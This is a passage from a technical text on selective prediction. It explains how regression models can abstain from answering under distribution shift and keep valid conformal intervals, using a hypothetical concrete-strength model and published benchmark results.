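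The error bound does not apply here, because it assumes that the held-out cases and the new queries are independent draws from the same source. For the limit of 5 MPa, the builder measured a failure rate of 2.9% on young specimens and could report an upper bound of 4.1%. If one answered query in five concerns a year-old specimen, and 60% of those estimates are wrong by more than 6 MPa, the failure rate among all answers is about 14%. Holding out more young specimens would tighten the bound, but it still would not apply to this mix of queries.

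A score for individual queries can also miss a failure of the whole model. Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, studied a model that ranked up to 100 American shares linked to AI by their expected return over 20 trading days. The average rank correlation between its scores and the actual returns was 0.072 from 2016 to 2023 and 0.010 from 2024, when the market's favourites changed. A second model, trained on past ranking errors, could still pick out the shares whose ranks were most likely to be wrong, but averages of its scores did not reliably show when the whole ranking had stopped working.

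Sanderink therefore added a second gate based on the model's recent performance. It separated good dates from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.75 in the later period. The AUROC is the chance that the gate scores a randomly chosen good date above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A gate based on a standard index of market volatility scored 0.45 over the whole sample. These figures come from one model and one main break, so they may not carry over to other settings. The approach would suit the plant with the altered cement, but it reacts late because recent performance can't be measured until the true outcomes are known.

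### Combining expected error with distance

Distance can't replace expected error either. In the mass-spectrum experiment, Jürgens and colleagues also refused queries based on their distance from the training data in the network's internal representation. The relative area was 0.985, nearly the same as for random refusals. They note that the network learned this representation to predict molecules, so it doesn't necessarily place difficult spectra far from easy ones.

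Gustafsson and colleagues got a more favourable result for this kind of score on their shifted image datasets. They compared refusing by predicted variance with refusing by density or by nearest-neighbour distance in the network's representation, setting every threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation scores. The density and distance scores did well compared with the alternatives, but the intervals for the answered images were still too narrow on many datasets.

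The two kinds of score detect different problems, so the simplest way to combine them is to have the model answer only if the query is close enough to the training data and its expected error is low enough. A weighted sum of the two scores would be a mistake, because a small predicted standard deviation could offset a large distance, and the year-old specimen could pass.

The builder sets the distance threshold first, then sets the expected-error threshold using only the held-out cases that pass the distance check. Suppose the distance rule refuses 4% of familiar specimens and the plant wants the model to answer 80% of them. The expected-error rule must then accept 80/96, or about 83%, of the specimens that remain. If the builder ignored the distance rule and set the expected-error threshold to accept 80% of all familiar specimens, the combined answer rate could be as low as 76%. An error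 bound should likewise count only held-out cases that pass both checks. The bound still covers only queries from the same source as those cases, but the distance rule removes many queries that plainly come from a different source.

Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, build the two checks into one rule. They treat refusal as the default and answer only if the data give enough evidence that the variance is below λ. The evidence depends on how many training cases lie near the query. If the method counts all cases within a fixed distance equally, and m is that count, the model answers when

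estimated variance ≤ λ(1 − z√(2/m)).

The constant z is 1.64 if the builder accepts a 5% chance of answering a query whose variance is really at λ. With λ = 25 MPa², the limit on the estimated standard deviation falls from 5 MPa to 4.1 MPa with 50 nearby specimens and 3.5 MPa with 20. With five or fewer, the right-hand side is negative, so the model refuses regardless of the estimate. This includes the year-old specimen, which has no neighbours. The plug-in rule sets z = 0 and so ignores the number of neighbours. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the limits for small m are rough.

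Noskov and colleagues tested the method on the aerofoil data after making high angles of attack rare in training and common in the test set. At the same answer rate, stricter values of z gave lower errors than the plug-in rule. The stricter versions could not reach high answer rates because they refused every query in the sparse regions, however large λ was. On a second dataset, with 8,192 rows and 12 inputs, the method clearly beat the plug-in rule when Noskov and colleagues measured closeness in a neural network's representation instead of the raw inputs.

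Their training sets still contained a fifth of the rare cases, so these tests resemble covariate shift with overlap more than extrapolation from 28 days to a year. Like other density measures, the rule also requires the builder to reduce a large set of inputs to the few that matter.

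## Refusing when the calibration data cannot support an interval

Refusal rules based on distance or expected error need a score and a threshold, which the builder chooses separately from the interval. Weighted conformal prediction produces refusals as part of the interval calculation. It adjusts the interval's width to the mix of queries the model receives, and it refuses a query by returning an infinitely wide interval when the calibration set contains too few similar cases.

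### The density ratio and the weighted quantile

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the plant had calibrated on 80 specimens aged 7 days and 19 aged 28 days, and a new customer then sent only 28-day specimens. The margin of 6 MPa could contain the true strength for as few as 53% of them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the margin by giving each case a weight, the density ratio:

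w(x) = (density of x among the queries)/(density of x in the calibration source).

A 7-day specimen gets a weight of 0 because the customer sends none. A 28-day specimen gets 1/(19/99), or about 5.2. The rest of the procedure resembles ordinary split conformal prediction:

1. Add up the weights of the n calibration cases and the query, and divide each weight by the total to get that case's share.
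2. Sort the calibration errors from smallest to largest.
3. Add up the shares in that order until they reach 1 − α. The error at that point is the margin q.
4. If all the calibration shares together fall short of 1 − α, set q to infinity.

In the example, 19 calibration specimens and the query have equal weights, so each has a 5% share. The shares add up to 90% at the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If that error is 11 MPa, the margin grows from 6 to 11 MPa.

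### Why the weighted interval is valid

Suppose you are shown all 100 specimens, including the query, but not told which one is the query. If the data are exchangeable, each specimen is equally likely to be the query. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the specimen's weight. This is because the joint density of any arrangement is the product of the calibration densities of all 100 specimens, which is the same in every order, multiplied by the weight of the specimen in the query's place.

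The query's error is therefore a random draw from the 100 errors, with each error's share as its probability. It is at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. The builder doesn't know the query's error, so the procedure treats it as infinite. This never makes the margin smaller, so the guarantee still holds.

Leaving out the query's share of the weight would invalidate the coverage guarantee. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration cases and a 90% target. Without the query's share, the margin is the ninth smallest error, and the interval's coverage is 9/11, or about 82%.

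The theorem requires that the relation between inputs and outcome stay the same, that the builder know the density ratio, and that every kind of query have some chance of appearing in the calibration data. The builder needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, which cancels when the builder computes the shares. Like the unweighted guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that about half of large sets fall short of the target even without a shift, so a builder who wants assurance about one set has to set a higher target.

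### How an infinite interval arises

The interval is infinite when the query's share of the total weight exceeds α. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and a 90% target (α = 0.1), this happens when the query's weight exceeds 11, because 11/(99 + 11) = 0.1.

| Query's weight | Total weight | Weight needed for 90% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 94th smallest error |
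| 11 | 110 | 99 | Largest error |
| 12 | 111 | 99.9 | Infinite |

A recipe that makes up 0.1% of the calibration source and 1.2% of the queries has a weight of 12. A calibration set of 99 specimens will usually contain none of it, so the calibration errors provide little information about that recipe. At a 95% target, the weight limit drops from 11 to 5.2, so stricter targets lead to more refusals.

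An infinite interval is useless to the engineer, so the system should report it as a refusal and withhold the point estimate too. Under the theorem, the interval still counts as containing the true value. So if the method refuses 40% of queries this way, the 90% guarantee can hold with only 83% coverage on the queries it answers.

The calibration density is zero at the year-old specimen, so its ratio is infinite and the method refuses it at any target. A distance rule would refuse it too, but the two methods differ on familiar queries. If the calibration set had only five 28-day specimens and the customer sent only 28-day specimens, each query's share would be one sixth. The weighted method would refuse them all, while a distance rule would accept them because each has close neighbours.

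The weight at which the interval becomes infinite also depends on the size of the calibration set. With 999 calibration cases of weight 1, a query's weight has to exceed 111. The method would answer a query for the rare recipe, which has a weight of 12, even though the set contains only about one specimen of that recipe. This does not violate the guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over all queries and only 1.2% of them use that recipe.

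Some versions of the method refuse at random. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) aims for the shortest possible sets by using a random draw to make the coverage exactly 90% instead of at least 90%. In the example with 99 calibration cases, the standard rule always refuses a query with a weight of 22. Li's formula gives an unbounded set with probability 0.9 − 0.1 × 99/22, or 45%, and a bounded one otherwise. An engineer who submitted the same specimen twice could get a refusal and then an answer, so the standard rule is better for deciding when to refuse.

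### Estimating the weights

Builders rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the inputs of recent queries from those of the calibration set. If the classifier gives inputs x a probability p of being a query, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to the constant that cancels. Training requires no true outcomes, but it requires a batch of queries, so builders can't use this method on the first query that arrives. A single year-old specimen in a large batch of ordinary ones may also have too little influence on the classifier to get the very large weight it should.

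Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on the aerofoil noise data, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. They created the shift by resampling the test cases so that two of the five inputs had different distributions.

| Queries and method | Average interval coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, exact weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

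Logistic regression and random forests gave the same average, but the forests' weights sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases a forest gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

This limit caps every weight at 99, which is sensible for numerical stability but can disable refusals. At a 90% target, the method refuses only if the query's weight is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight, so it can never refuse when that total is 891 or more. A builder who limits the weights should check that the largest allowed weight can still produce an infinite interval.

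### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

Five specimens with weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 3.2, which is the square of the summed weights (8²) divided by the sum of their squares (20). For the customer who sends only 28-day specimens, the effective sample size is 19, because the other 80 specimens have no weight. In the aerofoil experiment, coverage varied more from split to split when the method used weights. Tibshirani and colleagues also ran the unweighted method without a shift, on a random subset as large as the weighted data's effective sample size, and coverage varied almost as much as it had with weights.

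The effective sample size (ESS) also indicates roughly how often the method will refuse. The interval becomes infinite when a query's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times the total calibration weight, which is 1/9 of the total at a 90% target and 1/19 at 95%. If the weights average 1 in the calibration source, the average query weight equals the average squared weight in that source, which is about 1/ESS of the calibration total. A query of average weight therefore reaches the limit when the ESS falls to about 9 at a 90% target or 19 at 95%, and heavier queries reach it at a larger ESS.

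Pournaderi shows that the variability of coverage depends not only on the effective sample size but also on whether the cases with large errors have large weights. Suppose 200 calibration cases have an effective sample size of 100 and the target coverage is 90%. If the weights are unrelated to the errors, Pournaderi's formula gives the coverage a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, the same as for 100 unweighted cases. If the queries that fall outside their intervals have twice the average weight, the standard deviation is 4.1 points.

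### Refusals in the engineering benchmark

Lawal and colleagues included a weighted form of conformalised quantile regression in their benchmark, with a 95% target and weights estimated by logistic regression. The table shows the share of queries the method refused and its interval coverage on those it answered.

| Dataset | ESS, soft shift | Refused, soft shift | Interval coverage, soft shift | Refused, hard shift | Interval coverage, hard shift |
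|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| CCPP | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| C-MAPSS | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air Quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, the method refused 85% of queries on average, and 98% on the five extrapolation datasets. The calibration data contained no information about those queries, so refusing was right. Methods that always answered missed more than half of the true values there.

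The protection is incomplete on Concrete. The method gave intervals for about eight old specimens in each of five runs, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. That figure is imprecise because there were so few cases, but it is far below 95%. The exact density ratio for these specimens is infinite, so with exact weights the method would have refused them all. The classifier gave them finite weights, some small enough to produce a finite interval.

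The builder could not have detected the problem from the effective sample size. It was 60 on Concrete under hard shift, higher than under soft shift, and 86 on Naval, where the method refused every query. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the calibration cases and does not include the query's own weight. A builder should also monitor the refusal rate.

Under soft shift the training data covered the whole range, yet the method still refused many queries on the three smallest datasets. Lawal and colleagues checked whether errors in the estimated weights caused these refusals. They had created the shift themselves, so they could compare the estimated weights with the exact ones on six datasets. The method refused 28% of queries when it used the exact weights and 26% when it used the estimated ones. Most of the difference came from Concrete, where the exact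 weights were less even and gave an effective sample size of 28, compared with 38 for the estimated weights.

More labelled cases in the thinly covered region would therefore have prevented these refusals, but a better classifier would not. A lower coverage target might also have prevented them, since a 90% interval needs only about half the effective sample size of a 95% one.

Weighting did improve the intervals that remained. On the same six datasets, average coverage rose from 91% to 95% with weighting, and coverage in the worst group rose from 83% to 92%. Some of this gain may come from refusing difficult queries, because the weighted figures exclude the 26% of queries that the method refused.

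### Choosing the weights and the answerable queries together

When many queries lie outside the calibration data, they also distort the weights for the other queries. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) shows how small classifier errors become large errors in the weights. If the true probability is 99% and the classifier gives 99.99%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the weight is 9,999 instead of 99. A few such weights can dominate the calibration set.

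Their alternative builds on kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and it corresponds to a set of features φ(x). The method looks for weights that make the weighted average of the calibration cases' features match the average of the queries' features. The selective version also chooses which queries to answer. For calibration inputs x₁ to xₙ and query inputs z₁ to zₘ, it minimises

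‖(1/n) Σ wᵢφ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ aⱼφ(zⱼ)‖²

under these constraints:

- each calibration weight wᵢ lies between 0 and a cap B;
- each selection value aⱼ lies between 0 (refuse) and 1 (answer);
- the average of the aⱼ is at least τ, the minimum answer rate;
- the average weight is close to the average selection value.

A query unlike any calibration case adds features that no weighting can match, so setting its aⱼ to 0 reduces the mismatch. Without the minimum answer rate, the optimiser could reach a perfect match by setting everything to 0 and refusing every query.

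Suppose 30% of the plant's queries are 7 days old, 50% are 28 days old and 20% are a year old, and that the kernel assigns no similarity between different ages. With τ at 80%, the method can refuse all the year-old specimens and match the rest exactly by giving weights of about 0.37 to each 7-day calibration specimen and 2.6 to each 28-day one. With τ at 90%, it has to answer some of the year-old queries, which it cannot match. If every query were a year old, it would still have to answer 90% of them.

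In practice, many selection values are close to 0 or 1. Laghuvarapu and colleagues keep the queries above a cut-off, recompute the weights for those queries alone, and take a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. They leave out the query's own share of the weight, so the method never produces an infinite interval and refuses queries only at the selection step.

They developed the method for classification, where the output is a set of labels and coverage is the share of sets that contain the right one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage differs from the target by at most

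C × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))/√ESS.

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance that remains between the two feature averages after weighting. C and ε describe how well the kernel's features can represent the relation between inputs and scores. Under this formula, refusing unmatched queries helps because it can both reduce the mismatch and raise the effective sample size. But the formula is too loose to certify a system. With δ at 5% and an effective sample size of 100, the last term alone is 62 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take an effective sample size of more than 15,000.

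The experiments used five datasets of molecules. In each, the test set was the 15% of molecules furthest from the dataset's centre in a standard description of chemical structure. The minimum answer rate was 50%, and the table shows coverage at a 90% target.

| Property predicted | Queries answered by selective version | Unweighted | Matching, all queries | Matching, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
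| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 71% | 69.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 58% | 58.6% | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| Entry to the brain (BBB-Martins) | 60% | 43.9% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 77% | 91.2% | 88.3% | 89.9% |
| Activity against HIV | 62% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 88.0% |

Over a range of targets, the selective version deviated from the target by 55% less on average than CoDrugKDE, an earlier method that estimates the two densities separately. But CoDrugKDE had to answer every query, while the selective version was evaluated only on the queries it kept. When matching also had to answer every query, its deviation was 19% smaller than CoDrugKDE's, so most of the advantage appeared only when it could refuse queries.

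On BBB-Martins, the method refused 40% of the molecules and still missed the target by more than 20 points, so its refusals are not evidence that the remaining queries are safe. A builder could apply the same weights to the absolute errors of a regression model, but Laghuvarapu and colleagues did not test this. The optimisation took 6 to 50 minutes per dataset, and the builder has to repeat it for each new batch of queries.

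### What reweighting cannot repair

Like any check on inputs, the classifier cannot detect the altered cement. The weights stay close to 1, the margin stays at 6 MPa and the method refuses no queries, even if every new specimen is 10 MPa weaker than the model predicts. In the engineering benchmark, the weighted intervals did well on the two conditional-shift datasets, but no theorem guarantees that result.

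Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound on the lost coverage that allows for changes of any kind. The builder fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example according to its date, and the query has a weight of 1. Let w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σwⱼ) be each calibration case's share. Then

interval coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

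Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if calibration case i and the query swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. With exchangeable data, every dᵢ is 0 and there is no loss of coverage. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the query.

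Suppose the plant tests its 99 calibration specimens in order of production, and the last 50 contain the new cement. In the worst case, dᵢ is 1 for the 49 old specimens and 0 for the new ones. The builder multiplies the weight by a constant factor for each step back in time.

| Factor per specimen | Largest possible loss of coverage | Query's share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 49 points | 1.0% | Finite |
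| 0.98 | 26 points | 2.3% | Finite |
| 0.95 | 7 points | 5.0% | Finite |
| 0.90 | 0.5 points | Just over 10% | Infinite |

Discounting data from the old cement faster reduces the possible loss, but it also reduces the effective sample size, and at a factor of 0.90 the system refuses every query. Barber and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with 90% target coverage. Coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the intervals became about 7% wider.

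The plant cannot calculate the bound from old data, because the distances depend on how the new specimens behave. Barber and colleagues argue that a builder often needs only a rough idea of the change, such as that recent cases are more relevant than old ones. The bound also requires fixed weights. If the weights depend on the inputs, as density ratios do, the distances have to be conditional on the weights. Reweighting the inputs does not reduce the part of the distances that comes from a changed relation between inputs and outputs.

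When the query is the year-old specimen, every calibration case may come from a distribution unlike the query's, so all the distances may be close to 1. In that case, only weights close to zero on every calibration case rule out a large loss. Almost all the weight then falls on the query, which makes the interval infinite.

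## Keeping intervals valid for the queries that are answered

Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee holds on average over all the queries that arrive. If the model refuses some of them, the engineer sees intervals only for the rest, and those intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value 90% of the time.

### How refusal changes interval coverage

Suppose the hypothetical concrete-strength model receives 1,000 queries similar to its calibration data and returns intervals whose width varies with the mix. 100 of the intervals miss the true strength, which matches the intended 90% coverage. The plant then refuses the 300 queries with the widest intervals. If this removes only 15 of the misses, the other 85 remain among the 700 answered queries, and coverage there falls to 615/700, or 87.9%, compared with 95% for the refused queries.

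Refusal can also raise interval coverage. When every specimen had the same margin of 6 MPa, it raised coverage from 90% to 97%, because the uncertain specimens caused most of the misses. When the widths vary, a wide interval already allows for the uncertainty. The misses may then come mainly from intervals that are too narrow, and refusing queries with wide intervals does not remove those.

If the overall miss rate is α and the model answers a fraction a of the queries, the miss rate among the answered queries is at most α/a, because they cannot have more misses than all the queries together. With α at 10%, this bound is 14.3% at an answer rate of 70% and 50% at an answer rate of 20%.

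This worst case is routine in yes-or-no prediction. *Classification with Reject Option* studies a system that answers only when its conformal set contains exactly one label. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so refusing it removes no misses. Suppose 10% of the sets miss the true label, 30% contain both labels and none are empty. All the misses then fall among the 70% of queries that are answered, so 14.3% of the answers are wrong.

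Coverage can also fall after selection when models predict numerical outcomes in real data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care and kept only the predictions whose intervals were at most five days wide. Those intervals missed the actual stay more often than intended. Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, found a much larger drop in coverage when predicting house prices, where 90% intervals contained only 61.5% of the prices in a selected subset.

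A crude fix is to multiply the allowed miss rate α by the answer rate. To get 90% coverage on the 70% of queries it answers, the plant would aim for 93% on all of them. This works if the refusal rule doesn't depend on the calibration set, but it assumes the worst case, in which every miss falls on an answered query. Bao and colleagues found that it makes the intervals wider than necessary.

### Calibrating on the accepted cases

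A better repair calibrates the intervals on the kind of case the model will answer:

1. Fix the refusal rule using only the training data.
2. Apply it to the calibration set and drop the cases it refuses.
3. Sort the scores of the m cases that remain and take the one at position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉.
4. Use that score to set the interval for every query the rule accepts.

In the earlier example of conformalised quantile regression, calibration on all 99 specimens moved each end of the band outwards by 1.5 MPa. Suppose the plant refuses any specimen whose original band is wider than 7 MPa, and 69 of the 99 calibration specimens pass. The adjustment is now the 63rd smallest of those 69 specimens' scores, because ⌈70 × 0.9⌉ = 63. If that score is 2.1, each end moves outwards by 2.1 MPa instead. On the house prices, a version of this method raised coverage from 61.5% to 91.4%.

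The proof applies the earlier rank argument to the accepted specimens alone. If the specimens are independent draws from one source and the rule judges each specimen separately, then the accepted specimens are independent draws from the part of that source that the rule accepts. An accepted query is another such draw, so its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 70 among the accepted specimens, and the probability that the rank is 63 or less is 90%. The same reasoning works for any number of accepted specimens, so the guarantee also holds on average over that number.

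Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) prove a more general version in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*. They require only that the full set of cases be exchangeable and that the rule be symmetric, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change which of them it accepts. Swapping two accepted cases therefore leaves the accepted set the same, so the accepted cases are still exchangeable with one another, given which cases the rule accepted.

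The repair leaves fewer specimens for calibration. With 69 instead of 99, the standard deviation of coverage from one calibration set to another rises from 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points. A builder who wants 95% confidence that this particular set gives at least 90% coverage needs to use the 67th smallest score instead of the 63rd. If the rule accepts only one specimen in ten, about ten of the 99 remain, and the 90% interval has to use the largest of their scores.

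### Rules that use the calibration data

Builders often choose a refusal threshold after looking at the calibration set. Whether this does any harm depends on what they looked at.

The intervals stay valid if the limit for refusing queries is a percentile of the calibration inputs. Suppose the plant sorts the 99 specimens by band width and answers a query only if its band is narrower than the 70th narrowest. The 69 specimens below that limit form the new calibration set. Swapping one of them with an accepted query doesn't move the limit, because 69 specimens still fall below it, so the accepted cases remain interchangeable. Jin and Ren prove that the guarantee holds exactly in this case, for which Bao and colleagues had only an approximate result.

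Trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals is not safe, because intervals can be narrow by chance. Suppose ten candidate rules accept ten separate groups of 99 specimens, and the errors have the same distribution in every group. The group with the narrowest intervals then also has the lowest true coverage. If coverage varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the ten averages about 85% instead of 90%. Real candidates share most of their specimens, so the loss is usually smaller. Xu and colleagues use this kind of search to shrink their prediction sets, and they warn that their theorem doesn't apply to the result.

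As with error bounds, the remedy is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and calculate the interval on another. This also applies to a threshold that limits the error on answered queries, since choosing it requires true outcomes.

When a builder has several models, reporting the narrowest interval for each query can reduce coverage below the intended level. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an extreme example in which each interval either covers the full range or is empty. If four such 90% intervals miss independently, the narrowest one misses 34% of the time. Aiming each interval at 97.5% would restore 90% coverage. The paper's alternative makes the choice depend less on width. With four models, the builder can aim each interval at 95%, pick at random between the two narrowest, and still have at least 90% coverage.

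### Rules that depend on a batch of queries

Suppose ten specimens arrive together and the laboratory can test three. The model refuses the three with the widest bands and answers the other seven. The widest answered band is 6.8 MPa and the narrowest refused band is 7.4 MPa, so the threshold lies between these widths and now depends on the other queries in the batch.

The correct limit for calibration specimens is a band of 7.4 MPa, that of the first refused query, rather than 6.8 MPa. This is because a calibration specimen with a band of 7.1 MPa would also have been among the seven if it had replaced an answered query. Bao and colleagues raise the threshold in this way, and Jin and Ren derive the same limit from a general method called JOMI.

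For each answered query, JOMI swaps the query with each calibration case in turn and runs the refusal rule again. If the system would answer the case now in the query's place, that case joins a *reference set*. JOMI computes the interval from the scores in this set. The method works for any refusal rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, including one that chooses the best set of queries within a budget. The proof treats the calibration cases and the query as known, but not which of them is the query. Given that the system answered the query, each member of the reference set is as likely as the query to have been in that position.

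JOMI takes more computation when the refusal rule uses true outcomes. If the plant refuses final intervals wider than 10 MPa, the decision depends on the conformal adjustment, which is computed from the calibration specimens' strengths. A swap would move the query's unknown strength into the calibration set, so JOMI has to consider every value that strength could take. Jin and Ren give a shortcut for rules based on preliminary intervals, and it restored the intended coverage for the intensive-care patients. The result is occasionally two separate intervals. The plant can avoid this by limiting the width of the original band instead, because that band does not depend on the calibration strengths.

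Jin and Ren target *selection-conditional coverage*, the probability that the interval contains the true value given that the system answered. Bao and colleagues control the *false coverage-statement rate*, the expected share of reported intervals that miss, where a batch with no reported intervals counts as zero. These measures can differ greatly when queries arrive one at a time. If a system answers one query in ten and every interval it reports misses, its false coverage-statement rate is only 10%, but its selection-conditional coverage is zero. A plant that handles single specimens should therefore ask for selection-conditional coverage.

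### Selective conformal risk control

Xu and colleagues' method, which first appeared in December 2025, adds a guaranteed answer rate. The first stage sets the refusal threshold so that the system answers at least a chosen share of queries. The second stage uses the accepted calibration cases to keep the expected loss below α. The loss can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that never rises as the prediction set grows. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the second stage is ordinary calibration on the accepted cases.

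The exact version includes the new query's inputs when it computes the refusal threshold. This makes the rule symmetric, but the threshold must be recomputed for every query. The reusable version fixes both thresholds once, and its guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. That guarantee requires a large safety margin. Suppose the plant has 1,000 calibration specimens, answers 70% of queries, wants a miss rate of at most 10% and sets δ to 10%. Even with only one candidate for each threshold, no more than about 3.3% of the accepted calibration specimens may fall outside their intervals. With 99 specimens, no interval of finite width is guaranteed to meet the requirement.

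Xu and colleagues tested both versions on small photographs and on images of the retina. The two versions met their targets and gave nearly identical results, and their prediction sets were much smaller for accepted images than for refused ones. The agreement is surprisingly close given the size of the allowance. With 10,000 calibration photographs, a 70% answer rate and a 10% limit on the loss, the reusable version's formula should have kept the average loss to about 8%, but the reported figure was 9.6%. The experiments therefore seem to have used a smaller allowance than the theorem requires.

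They tested only classification and left numerical prediction to future work. The percentile rule is simpler for a plant that needs only average coverage. Its threshold is also fixed once, and Jin and Ren's proof gives an exact guarantee without the allowance.

### Training the interval and the refusal rule together

All these methods take the refusal rule as given. In *Selective Prediction Intervals* (November 2026), Rubi and Katz train it together with the interval in a system called SelPI. One neural network returns a lower end L, an upper end U and a number v between 0 and 1 that places the estimate inside the interval:

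estimate = vU + (1 − v)L.

If the interval contains the true value, the error of the estimate can't exceed the interval's width. Two failures can't be detected from the width. The interval can miss the true value, or it can contain the true value while the estimate is at the wrong end of the interval. SelPI has a separate gate for each failure, which is an additional output between 0 and 1. The system answers only if both gates exceed their thresholds.

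The *interval gate* learns from this loss:

average width + c₁√S × max(0, 0.95 − interval coverage)² + c₂ × max(0, target answer rate − answer rate)².

The gate's output g weights each case, S is the sum of those outputs, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The average width includes only intervals that contain the true value. Lowering g on a case whose interval misses the true value raises the weighted coverage and so reduces the first penalty. The second penalty stops the gate from lowering g everywhere.

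The *value gate* learns from the weighted squared error of the estimates:

Σ gᵢ(estimateᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ.

Each gate has its own target answer rate. If each accepts 85% of queries, they refuse at most 30% between them, so at least 70% pass both gates. Training adds a further penalty if the joint rate falls below that minimum. The network also has a second set of interval and estimate outputs that learn from every case, which keeps the shared layers from fitting only the cases that the gates accept. The builder discards these outputs after training. The builder sets the thresholds using a validation set and trains a new model for each target answer rate.

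### What width predicts

Rubi and Katz tested SelPI on 18 tabular datasets and two image datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. They compared warning signals by AUROC, which here is the chance that a failure gets a higher warning score than a success. Random guessing gives 0.5. A wider interval or a lower gate output counts as a stronger warning. A "large error" is one above the median among intervals that contain the true value.

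| Signal (median over 18 tables) | AUROC for interval misses | AUROC for large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Value gate | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among five networks' estimates | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Interval width was the best predictor of large errors, partly because it limits how large those errors can be. But wider intervals tended to miss the true value less often. In a typical table, when a missed case was paired with a covered one, the missed case had the narrower interval 62% of the time. The same pattern appears in the invented example, where the refused intervals had 95% coverage.

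The next table compares a learned gate with a limit on interval width. Both use the same trained predictor and answer about 70% of queries. Lower interval scores are better.

| Dataset | Interval coverage, gate | Interval coverage, width limit | Interval score, gate | Interval score, width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond prices | 97.3% | 89.0% | 0.26 | 2.28 |
| Concrete strength | 85.0% | 80.9% | 1.66 | 2.03 |
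| Wine quality | 81.2% | 70.1% | 5.39 | 9.29 |
| Power-plant output | 93.7% | 92.4% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Particulate matter | 94.3% | 93.5% | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Median of 18 tables | 94.6% | 88.7% | 1.40 | 2.25 |

The median miss rate was 0.054 with the gate and 0.113 with the width limit. The gate accepted intervals that were typically 9% wider but reduced the penalty for misses by 71%. Across all answer rates, a version with a single gate closed a median of 87% of the gap in interval score between the width limit and a perfect ranking.

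When Rubi and Katz added a gate to a finished predictor instead of training the two together, the typical error on answered queries was a median of 5.6% larger, and it was larger on 15 of the 18 tables.

### Where SelPI gains little

The gate had little advantage on power-plant output and particulate matter, where the uncertainty is similar for most inputs. It had almost none on a set of about 172,000 photographs labelled with people's ages. The interval score on that set was 51.95 with the gate, 52.99 with the width limit and 38.20 with a perfect ranking.

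The age photographs also show that joint training can harm the estimates. The original interval model answered every photograph with an average error of 7.68 years. A typical two-gate SelPI model that answered 70% to 80% of them had an average error of 8.16 years. SelectiveNet, an older system that learns when to refuse but returns no interval, had an error of 6.29 years at a similar answer rate.

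On the tables, SelPI's estimates were more accurate than SelectiveNet's in 14 cases, tied in two and less accurate in two. The comparison somewhat favours SelPI because Rubi and Katz tuned its settings with at least 149 trials per table but ran SelectiveNet with its published settings. They reported SelPI's median trial instead of its best, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

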